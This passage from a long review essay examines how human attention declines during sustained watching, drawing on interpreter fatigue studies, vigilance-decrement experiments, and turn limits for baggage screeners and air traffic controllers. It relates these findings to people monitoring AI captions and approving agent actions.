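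NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality* says that meaning errors usually appear after 30 to 45 minutes and that the interpreter may carry on for another half hour before noticing them. If that were right, a pair who changed over only when the active interpreter felt tired could have half an hour of poor interpreting in every turn. But the article refers only to unnamed studies, so its claim about the extra half hour deserves little weight.

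Interpreters do sometimes think they are performing below their normal level, as they did in the UN's 1999 test of remote interpreting. Nobody measured the quality of their work, so we don't know whether they were right. The strange set-up also gave them an obvious reason to doubt their performance, which interpreters don't have during a long turn in a familiar booth.

To find out whether interpreters are overconfident or merely inaccurate in judging their own work, researchers could ask them to rate each five minutes of their output and compare the ratings with independent scores. If they were overconfident, their ratings would stay level while the scores fell; if they were merely inaccurate, their ratings would be sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Calling their self-assessment "unreliable" could mean either. In both cases, it would be safer to change over at a fixed time or let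 the colleague decide than to rely on the interpreter's own judgment.

### No rise in omissions at a church training

In the master's thesis *Simultaneous Interpreting in Prolonged Turns* (National Taiwan Normal University, 2014), Kao studied recordings of interpreters who worked for longer than half an hour at a church training event in 2012. Omissions did not increase after the first 30 minutes. Silent pauses between phrases and sentences tended to become more common, but hesitation pauses showed no such trend.

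At the church event, the interpreters left out no more than before, but a small part of their delivery changed. This is close to the reverse of the Geneva pilot, where interpreters conveyed meaning less accurately but their delivery did not get worse.

Several things could explain the difference. Omissions are only one kind of meaning error, and the mildest on the Geneva scale, so Kao's interpreters might have mistranslated more without leaving more out. Religious teaching may be easier to keep up with, because speakers repeat themselves and an interpreter from the same church would know much of the vocabulary. The pauses might have grown longer because interpreters were waiting for a complete thought before speaking, or because the preacher slowed down, rather than because of fatigue.

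A master's thesis on a single event isn't enough to overturn the half-hour rule, but the pilot is too small for us to dismiss the thesis. The church interpreters were also working for a real audience. If the Geneva finding held for every kind of speech and every interpreter, their omissions would probably have risen too.

More recently, Shao and Defrancq looked for signs of fatigue in the voice. For *Fundamental frequency as an acoustic mirror of interpreters' cognitive states* (2025), they reanalysed recordings from an earlier English–Chinese experiment and measured pitch minute by minute. Average pitch rose as the interpreters went on. Shao and Defrancq linked this rise to fatigue, but they assumed that fatigue increased with time and didn't measure it separately. The rise could come from mental tiredness, a tired throat or growing excitement about the subject.

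The researchers also counted how many pieces of information the interpreter had heard but not yet delivered, to measure mental load at each moment. In most interpreters, a larger backlog went with higher pitch peaks and a wider pitch range. This is more informative because the backlog doesn't depend on elapsed time. Changes in pitch might eventually help a support interpreter judge when a colleague is struggling. They would be no use for monitors who work in silence, but a caption corrector's unfinished boxes are a similar backlog and easier to count.

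### How firm the half hour is

It is reasonable to believe that interpreters who go on long enough start to lose the speaker's meaning, some of them soon after half an hour. The pilot suggests this, and Gile's results explain how a small loss of capacity could hurt people who work so near their limit. There is much less evidence that anything in particular happens at 30 minutes. I would treat 30 minutes as a sensible precaution with some experimental support, and wouldn't be surprised if a large study changed it to 20 minutes for one kind of meeting and 45 for another.

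Korpal had ten trainees interpret one speech at about 107 words a minute and another at about 144. Their heart rates were higher during the faster speech, but their blood pressure did not differ significantly. Half an hour at the faster speed is about 4,300 words, which would take 40 minutes at the slower speed. If fatigue depends partly on how much people have interpreted, a limit in minutes will be too strict for slow speeches and too generous for fast ones.

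A better experiment would need several dozen interpreters and turns of at least an hour, because 30 minutes is too short to find an interpreter's limit. Different interpreters would have to hear the same passages at different points in the turn. Otherwise, errors caused by a difficult passage at minute 35 would look like fatigue, especially since experienced professionals can make nine serious errors in 100 seconds on a fairly easy text. The judges would have to score the samples without knowing which minute they came from.

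Two interpreters who share a booth lose very little by changing over at 25 minutes when they could have managed 40, because they are both there anyway and a second listener is useful for other reasons. An employer who has to hire a second monitor to copy the rule has more reason to ask for evidence about monitoring itself.

How well this evidence applies to people monitoring AI output may depend on how often the system makes mistakes. Someone correcting error-filled captions is much like Gile's interpreters, because each difficult line uses up effort that the next one needs. But when the system is nearly always right, the monitor has plenty of effort to spare for most of the turn, and Gile's model gives no reason to expect a decline at 30 minutes. If the monitor's attention fails anyway, the cause is something other than overload, and the decline might begin well before 30 minutes.

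## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare errors

People who watch for rare signals get worse at catching them over time, even when the watching looks easy. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have measured it since the 1940s. In many of their experiments, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes, and it was over within 35. In the Geneva pilot, interpreters' errors of meaning only began to increase after about half an hour, roughly when the decline in watching ends.

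### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes how trained and motivated observers missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a shift.

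Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948, reduced the job to a pointer moving round a plain white dial. The pointer took a step of the same size every second. Occasionally it skipped ahead by a double step, and the observer had to report it. By Shalev's account there were 12 double steps in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal. Different observers worked under different conditions:

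| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| One or two hours without a break | Observers missed more signals after the first half hour and did not recover |
| Two half-hour watches with half an hour off between them | The second watch was as good as the first |
| Two hours while also waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged more effort | Worse overall, then a sharp improvement after the message |
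| Two hours with a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour | No effect, although Mackworth had told observers to expect more signals then |

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and more slowly after that, though Shalev calls the decline drastic. An observer who caught ten of the 12 double steps at first would catch about nine later. That loss matters to someone hunting submarines, but it is smaller than the word "breakdown" in Mackworth's title suggests.

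Results from other laboratories varied. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one experiment and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two. Even fresh observers missed between 15% and 30% of the signals, and shorter turns would not have prevented those misses.

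### Most of the loss comes early

Mackworth compared one half hour with the next, so he couldn't tell when in the first half hour the decline began. Teichner (1972) criticised the whole field for this in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pointing out that researchers usually averaged detections over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the part of the curve that changes fastest.

Teichner plotted the results of 37 studies together. When the signal was static, such as a spot of light, detection declined only slightly, and almost all of the decline occurred within about 35 minutes. The decline was larger when the signal moved, as on Mackworth's clock, and he attributed the difference to tired eyes. If he was right, Mackworth's experiment, the most famous in the field, overstates how much attention fades, and the static results are a better guide for someone who reads text on a screen.

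The way detection declines during a turn limits how much shorter turns can help. Suppose a monitor starts a turn catching 85% of errors, this rate falls steadily to 75% over the first 30 minutes and then stays there, and every break restores it fully. The monitor would catch about 76% of errors over a two-hour turn, 80% over a 30-minute turn and 82.5% over a 15-minute turn. Cutting turns from two hours to 30 minutes would therefore catch about four more errors in every hundred, but would still miss 20.

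### Poorer discrimination or more caution

By 1963, experimenters disagreed about whether the decline came from lost sensitivity or a shift in response bias. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that their observers had become more cautious. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, whose observers watched a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused, concluded that sensitivity had fallen.

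In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. *The vigilance decrement* explains that he divided tasks by how fast events arrive and by whether the observer has to remember what a normal one is like. In his main experiment, people listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. One group heard bursts of noise and had to notice when a burst contained a tone. Parasuraman called this a simultaneous task because everything they needed was in the burst. Another group heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual. This task was successive because they had to compare each tone with a remembered standard. At both speeds, one sound in 15 was a signal.

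Hits and false alarms both fell in all four combinations, so observers seem to have become more cautious about reporting signals. Sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the standard and the sounds came fast. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, observers caught fewer signals in every version but lost sensitivity only when both lights dimmed together, which left no brighter light to compare them with.

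Even that combination does not always reduce sensitivity. The pointer on Norman Mackworth's clock moved every second, and the observer had to remember the size of a normal step. But when Jane Mackworth compared that clock with the smoothly moving one in 1968, sensitivity fell only on the smooth one. Much of the decline Norman Mackworth found may therefore have come from observers becoming more cautious about reporting a signal.

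The distinction suggests an inexpensive improvement to live oversight: putting the reference on the screen. A monitor who sees the source text beside its translation can compare the two directly, while one who checks captions against speech has to remember what the speaker said a few seconds ago. Displaying the reference would remove this demand on memory, which is one of Parasuraman's two conditions.

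It is harder to say whether captions arrive "fast". In a 1977 summary of Parasuraman's work, the psychologist John Swets put the boundary between slow and fast at one event every 2.5 seconds. Caption boxes that arrive every five or six seconds are slower than that, but each contains a dozen words, any of which could be wrong.

See and colleagues (1995) later combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many outside Parasuraman's fast, memory-heavy category. The average effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55, in units based on how much scores varied within a study. These figures can't be converted into missed errors per hour.

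See's group also separated sensory signals, such as a change in brightness, from symbolic ones, such as a particular digit. A faster stream was associated with a much larger loss when people had to remember a brightness or loudness, but with a slightly smaller loss when they had to remember symbols, which is closer to checking captions. So Parasuraman's rule about speed, which he based on tones and lights, may not hold for text.

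### When there are almost no false alarms

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity comes from the way researchers calculate it. In an easy task, people make hardly any false alarms, so if they become more cautious, their hit rate falls but their false alarm rate barely can. The formula then gives a lower sensitivity score even if they discriminate as well as before.

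Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors early in a turn and 75% later, with no false alarms among 200 sound outputs in either period. The formula for d′, the measure of sensitivity, can't use a rate of zero, so the analyst substitutes the same small number for both periods, and d′ falls by 0.61. But the true false alarm rate might have dropped from one in 600 to one in 5,000, in which case sensitivity didn't change. A sample of 200 outputs per period is far too small to detect that drop.

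To test the idea, Thomson's group asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and gave some of them lures, words for animals without four legs. The lures produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, people had become more cautious but no less able to tell the two apart. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to both the theory and the methods. *The vigilance decrement* partly agrees with both groups, arguing that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts but that this doesn't justify dismissing all of them.

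Newer work adds lapses of attention to caution and poor discrimination as a cause of missed signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the three by varying how strong the signals were. Someone who has lost sensitivity mostly misses faint signals, while someone whose attention has lapsed misses obvious ones too. They found evidence of all three. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a large existing dataset and found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

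When monitors miss errors that anyone would recognise on a second look, their attention has probably lapsed. Better training in what errors look like would do little to prevent these lapses.

### A single failure, and four drones

In most of these experiments, signals are only moderately rare, and observers know more are coming. Someone who monitors a good AI system might see one serious failure in a week. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to this with a flight simulation in which an automated engine monitor failed only once. According to a set of anonymous reading notes, *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, some participants watched the engine display while steering and managing fuel, some only watched the display, and some did a simple visual watching task.

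Sessions lasted half an hour. Among the people with several jobs and those with the simple task, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. The people who watched only the engine display did equally well at both times. The people with several jobs caught the automation's failure less often than people running the system by hand caught the same faults.

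The notes don't include detection rates. Each person also faced only one failure, so the result is a single hit or miss per person, which can't separate caution from inattention. But the experiment suggests that side tasks are a poor remedy for a dull monitoring job if they take people's eyes off the display. A display complicated enough to hold attention may work better.

A 2018 drone simulation led by researchers at the University of Central Florida more closely resembled approving an agent's actions. Each of the 131 students supervised four drones for two hours. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked tanks as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to accept or overrule the recommendation. The software was right 87% of the time for half the students and 60% for the rest.

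Accuracy on the strike decisions held steady for about 45 minutes with the less reliable software, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. It dipped less with the more reliable software. On an easier task, counting symbols, accuracy fluctuated in the first hour and mostly held steady in the second. These students stayed accurate for longer than Mackworth's observers, perhaps because they had something to decide on every screen. They rated their workload at 32 to 40 out of 100, a little below the 44 that caption editors reported in Kuhn and colleagues' test.

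The students also accepted the software's strike recommendations less often as time went on. Automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has usually been right, would be expected to have the opposite effect. Software that is wrong at least one time in eight may not be reliable enough to make people complacent. The exact timing of the dip is uncertain because each 15-minute block contained only seven to nine decisions of each kind and the software's accuracy varied a little between blocks.

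### How much a break restores

Mackworth's half-hour break is the clearest evidence that rest works. Observers who watched for 30 minutes and then rested for 30 came back fully recovered. This schedule is expensive because each person spends half the time off the display. Mackworth also tested only one break, so his results don't cover anything close to a day with six turns at the display.

Much shorter breaks can help too. Jenkins (1958) had people watch a version of Mackworth's clock while pressing buttons in response to flashes of light. Without breaks, they caught fewer double steps and responded more slowly as the session went on. With a 30-second break every five minutes, both declines were much smaller. McCormack (1958) interrupted people after 40 minutes and found that they responded faster afterward, especially after a longer interruption.

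Rest takes up about a tenth of the working time in Jenkins's schedule, compared with half in Mackworth's. Someone who approves an agent's actions could follow Jenkins's schedule alone, provided the agent waits during each pause. A caption corrector would need a colleague to cover the pauses, because five or six caption boxes would otherwise go out unchecked during each one. These experiments don't establish how much rest is enough between the 30 seconds Jenkins used and Mackworth's half hour, and Jenkins's schedule reduced the decline without removing it.

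Detection sometimes recovered without rest. Mackworth's telephone message improved detection for about half an hour, according to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, although the observer never left the clock. The message both interrupted the observer and urged them to try harder, so we can't tell which helped. Corcoran and colleagues (1977) suddenly made the sounds louder halfway through a listening task, and people caught more signals for the rest of the session. Ariga and Lleras (2011) argued that brief, rare mental breaks prevent the decline by letting people drop the goal of the task and pick it up again.

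Continuous side tasks gave mixed results. Bakan found in 1959 that observers missed fewer signals when an extra task kept them attentive, but Mackworth's observers did worse while listening for the telephone, and Molloy and Parasuraman's multitaskers also did badly. A temporary interruption seems safer than a continuous second task.

*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, reviews 52 studies of ways to keep people vigilant. Of 18 strategies, it lists sleep and breaks, ingestion (of caffeine, for example), meditation and changes of task as the most sustainable in real workplaces. The list is a judgement about what is practical, and it doesn't help much with planning a rota because it groups a night's sleep with a five-minute pause.

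### Three explanations, and what each predicts

If we knew why attention fades, we could better predict the effects of breaks nobody has tested. The oldest modern explanation is that keeping attention on a dull display takes effort, which drains a limited supply of mental resources faster than it refills.

Another explanation is underload, where repetition makes responding automatic and the mind drifts off. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, by Sharpe and Tyndall, calls this mindlessness theory. Thomson and colleagues (2015) combine the two explanations. They propose that after an hour people have as much attention to give as before but less control over where it goes, so daydreams take more of it.

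Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed that people continually weigh a task against whatever else they could be doing with their minds. As a watch continues without a signal, the alternatives start to seem more worthwhile, and people put in less effort without necessarily deciding to.

None of these theories is precise enough to give exact predictions, but they lean in different directions:

| Explanation | Breaks | A busier task | Rewards |
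|---|---|---|---|
| Mental resources run down | Longer rest restores more; a demanding job during the break restores little | Makes the decline steeper | Help little once resources are low |
| Too little to do, so the mind wanders | Any change helps, even a short one | Reduces the decline, up to a point | Help until monotony takes over again |
| Other things seem more worthwhile | Help if people can do the thing they were drawn to | Helps if the extra work seems worth doing | Help at once, for as long as people want the reward |

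See's group found bigger losses of sensitivity in more demanding tasks, which supports the resource theory. McCormack's finding that longer interruptions helped more than short ones also fits the theory. But Sharpe and Tyndall object that it can't easily explain how quickly people recover after a brief pause or a change of task. The telephone message and the drone students' late recovery are hard to explain for the same reason. Those students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over, and they improved without any rest.

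Underload explains the effects of the message and Bakan's extra job well. It explains Jerison (1963) less well, where people watched three displays at once and their performance began to fall from the first signal. But in the 1960s, Adams and colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours, and performance hardly declined, although people missed plenty of signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats this contradiction as unresolved. Loeb and colleagues (1987) may have found part of the answer, since extra mental demand in their experiments helped only up to a fairly low level and then made performance worse.

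The idea that people withdraw effort fits the late recovery best, but experiments that paid people for catches late in a watch would provide better evidence. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that motivation has a modest effect but deny that it can reliably override the decline. Melrose and colleagues (2019) found that jumping spiders' detections fell from about 57% to 40% in about 12 minutes, compared with a drop from 80% to 70% in humans. It seems unlikely that the spiders were withdrawing effort to attend to something more worthwhile, though spiders and people may decline for different reasons.

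*The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover everything and that several probably operate at once. All three explanations predict that breaks help, but they differ on what people should do during them. A monitor who spends a break helping a colleague is not resting if the problem is depleted resources, but may be getting the change they need if the problem is monotony.

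### Is the decline real outside the laboratory?

By 1972, Teichner was complaining that researchers were proposing theories to explain a decline that was "more presumed than established". None of the studies he examined met his original standards, so he had to relax those standards to have anything to analyse. He was particularly bothered by how the studies handled practice. Participants usually got a short warm-up with frequent signals, then one or two test sessions with much rarer signals.

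Craig (1978) showed how that could produce a decline without fatigue. People who start out expecting too many signals flag too much at first, then adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Both hits and false alarms fall, as they did in Parasuraman's experiment. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea. Somebody who has monitored the same AI system for months has already learned how often it fails, so this part of the laboratory decline shouldn't recur in every turn. It could return whenever a new version of the system makes fewer errors than the old one.

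Critics also point out that real watchkeepers rarely stare at a single display without a break. They talk, fetch coffee and answer the telephone, and interruptions like these helped in the laboratory. Their displays are usually more complicated than a blank dial, and they have more practice than student volunteers. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and performance then stayed stable throughout the session.

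Sharpe and colleagues reply that the decline also occurs in real occupations. They cite a recent review that found performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Experience reduced the decline among lifeguards but didn't remove it. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) often exceeded 0.70, and Sharpe and colleagues take this to mean that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance.

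That reading is too strong. When researchers test the same people repeatedly, partial eta squared leaves out the stable differences between them. If every lifeguard's hit rate fell by about one percentage point, say from 85% to 84%, partial eta squared could be close to 1, even though the drop would hardly matter and some lifeguards might be far better than others throughout. A high value shows that a decline is consistent, but we'd need the hit rates to know whether it is large. Some of their other evidence, on radiologists after night shifts and sailors who slept badly, has more to do with sleep than with time on task.

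Sharpe and colleagues are more convincing about passive monitoring of rare failures, where the critics' objections are weakest. A monitor whose AI system nearly always works gets few natural breaks from the task and little practice at catching real failures. Sharpe and colleagues expect the monitor to disengage further as the system improves, and to be least prepared when the system fails. They also say it is an open question whether human attention has a fixed limit. It is reasonable to expect the monitor's performance to decline somewhat, probably within the first half hour. The laboratory evidence is much less useful for predicting whether that decline will mean two missed errors in a hundred or twenty.

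### Which kinds of monitoring resemble interpreting

Interpreters and radar observers both have to attend continuously to a stream they can't pause, but they have little else in common. Live oversight falls between them:

| | Simultaneous interpreting | Mackworth's clock | Checking accurate captions | Approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Often over 100 words a minute | 60 steps a minute | 10 to 12 boxes a minute | Varies; the agent waits |
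| Memory load | Heavy: meaning, names and figures, constantly changing | Light: the size of one normal step | Moderate: the last few seconds of speech | Heavy if the monitor must recall earlier steps; lighter with a good log |
| Response | Almost constant speech | A rare report | A rare edit | A decision every time, nearly always "yes" |
| Feedback | Own voice and a colleague, but little about errors of meaning | None in the standard test | Little about missed errors | Sometimes, when a bad action has visible results |
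| Boredom | Usually low | High | High | High if requests are frequent and nearly all sound |

Having to respond may matter more than it appears to. When an interpreter stops paying attention, everyone notices the silence within seconds, but a caption checker who does the same looks like one who has found nothing wrong. In an earlier drone simulation, the decline disappeared when people could click to destroy each threat they detected, perhaps because detecting something then had a result. Approving an agent's actions also requires a response, but clicking "yes" can become automatic when that is nearly always the answer.

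Feedback is easier to change than most of the other factors that affect detection. Mackworth found that telling observers how they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection over time. To get this feedback, monitors would need someone to tell them about the errors they missed.

Correcting captions full of errors is the kind of live oversight most like interpreting, and under Gile's effort model its failures would be due to overload. When the recogniser is accurate, the same job is more like monitoring a radar screen, because errors are rare. Waiting for alerts is even less like interpreting, and limiting the length of a turn may matter less there than how the alert is delivered. In a driving simulator study for the University of Washington thesis, people took over from the automation faster after an emergency-style warning than after a less urgent one.

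Supervising a machine interpreter could be the worst combination of demanding work and rare errors. The monitor has to follow two languages at once, continuously, and if the machine is good, that effort rarely turns up an error. Monitors might struggle to keep up during a difficult speech and lose focus during an easy one.

A team could find out whether its monitors are overloaded or underloaded by tracking how their attention changes with the system's accuracy. If they are overloaded, their attention should decline sooner on days when the system makes many errors, and lighter work or a second person would help. If they are underloaded, it should decline sooner on days when the system makes few errors, and reducing their work would make things worse.

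## Time limits and performance in security screening and air traffic control

Airport baggage screeners and air traffic controllers already have limits on how long they can watch continuously. In the European Union, a screener normally stops reviewing X-ray images after 20 minutes, while a US controller may spend up to two hours at a position. Tests of professional screeners suggest that most could continue for 30 or 40 minutes and catch nearly as many threats, unless the bags come quickly. The controllers' limit is harder to judge. A study published in 2026 tested controllers at work, but it compared the start and end of a shift, which can't show how long a single turn should be.

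### The 20-minute rule

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the screening limit. People who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then take at least 10 minutes away from reviewing them. The rule applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, so a screener at a quiet checkpoint could stay at the screen for longer. Two recent amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), left the rule unchanged.

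Screeners don't necessarily rest during those 10 minutes. According to Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), they can move to another post, where they might help passengers prepare their bags, watch the metal detector or search luggage by hand. This makes the rule fairly cheap for an airport, which needs people at those posts anyway. A captioning company that copied it would have to find its monitors other work for a third of their time, or pay them to rest.

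The rule takes up more working time when an airport moves its screening to a separate room, because screeners have to walk back and forth. Its scientific basis is uncertain. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) says that the rule did not come from research on X-ray images and probably came from laboratory work on vigilance. The paper's source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert.

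### An hour at the screen, with and without breaks

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), 71 professional screeners spent an hour looking for guns, knives and bombs in a simulated screening task. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Each screener did the test twice, a few weeks apart. Half the bags contained a threat in one session, and one in eight did in the other.

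Sensitivity did not fall over the hour in either group. It rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were warming up or getting used to the test. The breaks did not affect accuracy, although screeners who had none reported more distress. In 2019, Chavaillaz and colleagues had already found that novices performed similarly whether they took 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked.

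The screeners did change how ready they were to flag a bag. False alarms rose after the first 20 minutes when half the bags held a threat, and fell when one in eight did. After that, the threshold for flagging a bag stayed the same. The researchers had told everyone how common threats would be, but screeners apparently had to experience it before they adjusted. Craig thought this kind of adjustment could be mistaken for fatigue in laboratory studies, and here it occurred in professional screeners.

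The experiment also revealed a problem with d′, the usual measure of sensitivity, which came out higher when threats were rarer. Buser considers it implausible that screeners get better at finding threats when there are fewer to find. The formula assumes that sound items and bad ones vary equally in how suspicious they look, but bags with threats seem to vary more. An alternative measure allows for this:

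- d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of impressions from harmless bags divided by the spread from bags with threats. If the two spreads are equal, s is 1 and the formula gives d′. Estimates of s were about 0.65 in the experiment and close to 0.6 in earlier X-ray studies.

This could matter to anyone who compares monitors before and after an AI upgrade. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of sound outputs. After the upgrade, errors are rarer, and the monitor catches 79% of them and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.45, which suggests the monitor has improved. But if s is 0.6, d_a is 2.17 both times, so the monitor has only become more cautious about flagging. Nobody has established the right value of s for captions or agent actions, but a team shouldn't assume it is 1.

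An hour without a decline is encouraging, but missing a bomb in a simulation has no consequences, and threats at a real checkpoint are far rarer than one bag in eight. The researchers also scored only the first 24 images in every five minutes. If the threats were spread evenly, each screener in the session with fewer threats saw about a dozen scored threats per 20 minutes. That is enough to compare groups but not to tell whether a particular person's performance had declined.

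### Four months at a working airport

Buser and colleagues then studied the question at an international airport. For 18 weeks, 22 screeners could review images for up to 60 minutes at a time and stop sooner if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room near the checkpoint. The researchers measured hit rates using fake threats that software inserted into the X-rays of real bags.

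The long-session group averaged 35 minutes and caught 85.5% of the planted threats, while the control group averaged 21 minutes and caught 85.7%. The groups were small and hit rates varied a lot among screeners, so the true difference could be about four percentage points in either direction.

Within the longer sessions, the effect of time on task depended on how many images the screener checked per minute. The estimates below apply the study's published odds ratios to a typical screener around midday. "Earlier" and "later" mean one standard deviation below and above the average time on task, and "slow" and "fast" mean the same for pace.

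| Images per minute | Hit rate earlier in the session | Hit rate later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Fast | 87% | 81% |

The drop at the average pace was not statistically significant, but the data were consistent with anything from no change to a loss of three or four points, so the researchers' description of "stable" is slightly too strong. At a fast pace the loss is large enough to matter, though only 15% of the images came at a pace the researchers counted as high.

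Screeners also became slightly quicker as a session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. The researchers explain this with Rubinstein's (2020) theory that people save effort by hurrying and saying "threat" less often. Saving effort in this way differs from running out of mental resources, which should make people slower, and from boredom, which should do most harm when there are few bags to look at.

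However, the direction of cause isn't certain. The researchers measured workload by the number of images each screener dealt with per minute. That number rises when the queue is long, but also when a screener rushes. Some of the drop at a fast pace may therefore come from people who were hurrying for their own reasons.

An earlier study at a different airport found a steeper decline. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed sessions of up to 30 minutes and found no drop when screeners handled 5.4 images a minute or fewer. At faster paces, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Buser's screeners averaged about seven images a minute, which is above that threshold, but showed no clear decline at that pace. Their quiet room and freedom to stop when they liked may have helped, but the bags and equipment could also have differed.

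On average, screeners in the long-session group said the best length for a session was 32 minutes. They said it became difficult to continue at about 39 minutes. Buser and colleagues conclude that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, provided that other airports with remote screening get similar results and that trials at ordinary checkpoints follow. They don't recommend sessions of a full hour.

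They also found that differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. An airport might therefore catch more threats by training or reassigning its weakest screeners than by changing everyone's sessions. The same could well be true of a monitoring team.

### Two hours at a controller's position

Air traffic controllers work much longer turns. Under the 2016 agreement between the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the controllers' union, they should not have to work more than two consecutive hours without a break away from the operational area (NATCA, 2016). The two sides still referred to that agreement in their later fatigue deal (NATCA, 2024).

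IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, has a slightly stricter policy, but it is a professional body's recommendation and has no legal force.

| Job | Longest turn | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU baggage screening (European Commission) | Normally 20 minutes | At least 10 minutes without images |
| US air traffic control (NATCA) | 2 hours | A break away from the operational area, with no set length |
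| Control without radar or other displays (IFATCA) | 2 hours | At least 30 minutes away from the working environment |
| Control with radar or other displays (IFATCA) | 90 minutes | At least 30 minutes away from the working environment |

The US two-hour limit is flexible, because breaks depend on staffing and workload, and a supervisor can recall a controller from one. If controllers at a facility routinely work longer than two hours, the union and management have to meet and make a plan. Controllers are most likely to exceed the limit when the facility is short-staffed, which is probably also when they most need a break.

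US rules have been slow to specify how long a break should be. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) called only for supervisors to keep breaks to "a reasonable duration". In July 2024, the FAA and the union agreed to develop a policy with a minimum length for recuperative breaks. FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), the notice that followed in August 2026, repeats that aim but sets no minimum. Its one change is to the rule on sleep, which the 2014 order barred during any period with assigned duties. Supervisors must now not let anyone sleep in areas where controllers are handling aircraft.

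The rules on rest between shifts are more exact. In 2024, the FAA announced a minimum rest of 10 hours between ordinary shifts, rising to 12 hours on either side of a midnight shift. The following year, it agreed with the controllers' union, NATCA, to suspend the 12-hour rest before midnight shifts for the 2026 schedule. NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) attributes this to short staffing. The 12-hour rest after a midnight shift still applies. The FAA notice that made the change, *Basic Watch Schedule* (2025), runs until 31 December 2026.

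Controllers may manage longer turns than screeners because they have more to do. They talk to pilots, make decisions and see aircraft respond, so in this respect they are more like interpreters than Mackworth's observers. Longer turns also mean fewer relief briefings, in which one controller explains the traffic to the next. But the two-hour limit alone is not evidence that controllers are as alert in the last ten minutes as in the first.

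### Seventeen controllers before, during and after work

*Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They took a three-minute reaction test within an hour before a shift, during a break, and within an hour after finishing. A signal appeared every three seconds, and the controllers had to press a button as quickly as possible. The researchers collected 471 usable tests.

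Controllers reacted more slowly after work than before it and had more lapses (responses that took over half a second). Misses (responses that took over a second) were rare and did not increase significantly. Average reaction time during the break was much like that before the shift. The researchers think controllers gave up some speed to stay accurate.

Drogoul and colleagues call the slowing a time-on-task effect, but by the end of a shift a controller has also been awake for longer and reached a different point in the body's daily rhythm. The researchers had no objective record of how the controllers had slept. They also didn't measure how long each had just spent at a position, so a controller tested after a two-hour turn would have looked the same in the data as one tested after 40 minutes.

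The effect of night work is also hard to isolate. The "daytime" group included shifts that began at around 4 a.m., so those controllers must have got up in the middle of the night, and the "nighttime" group included evening shifts that ended at midnight. Controllers felt much sleepier on the later shifts. Their average reaction times were not significantly slower, but their fastest responses slowed by the end of the shift.

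The researchers also compared the controllers with 36 young adults who had been awake for 20 hours. The controllers reacted more slowly than this group even before starting work, which Drogoul and colleagues take as a sign of lasting fatigue from lost sleep. Age may also explain the difference, since the controllers averaged 42 and the comparison group 23, and reactions generally slow with age.

To test the two-hour limit, researchers would need to measure the same controllers early and late in a turn, at the same time of day and after similar sleep. They would also need a test closer to the job than a button test, because many tired people can concentrate for three minutes when they know someone is measuring them.

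### Why professionals can do better than volunteers

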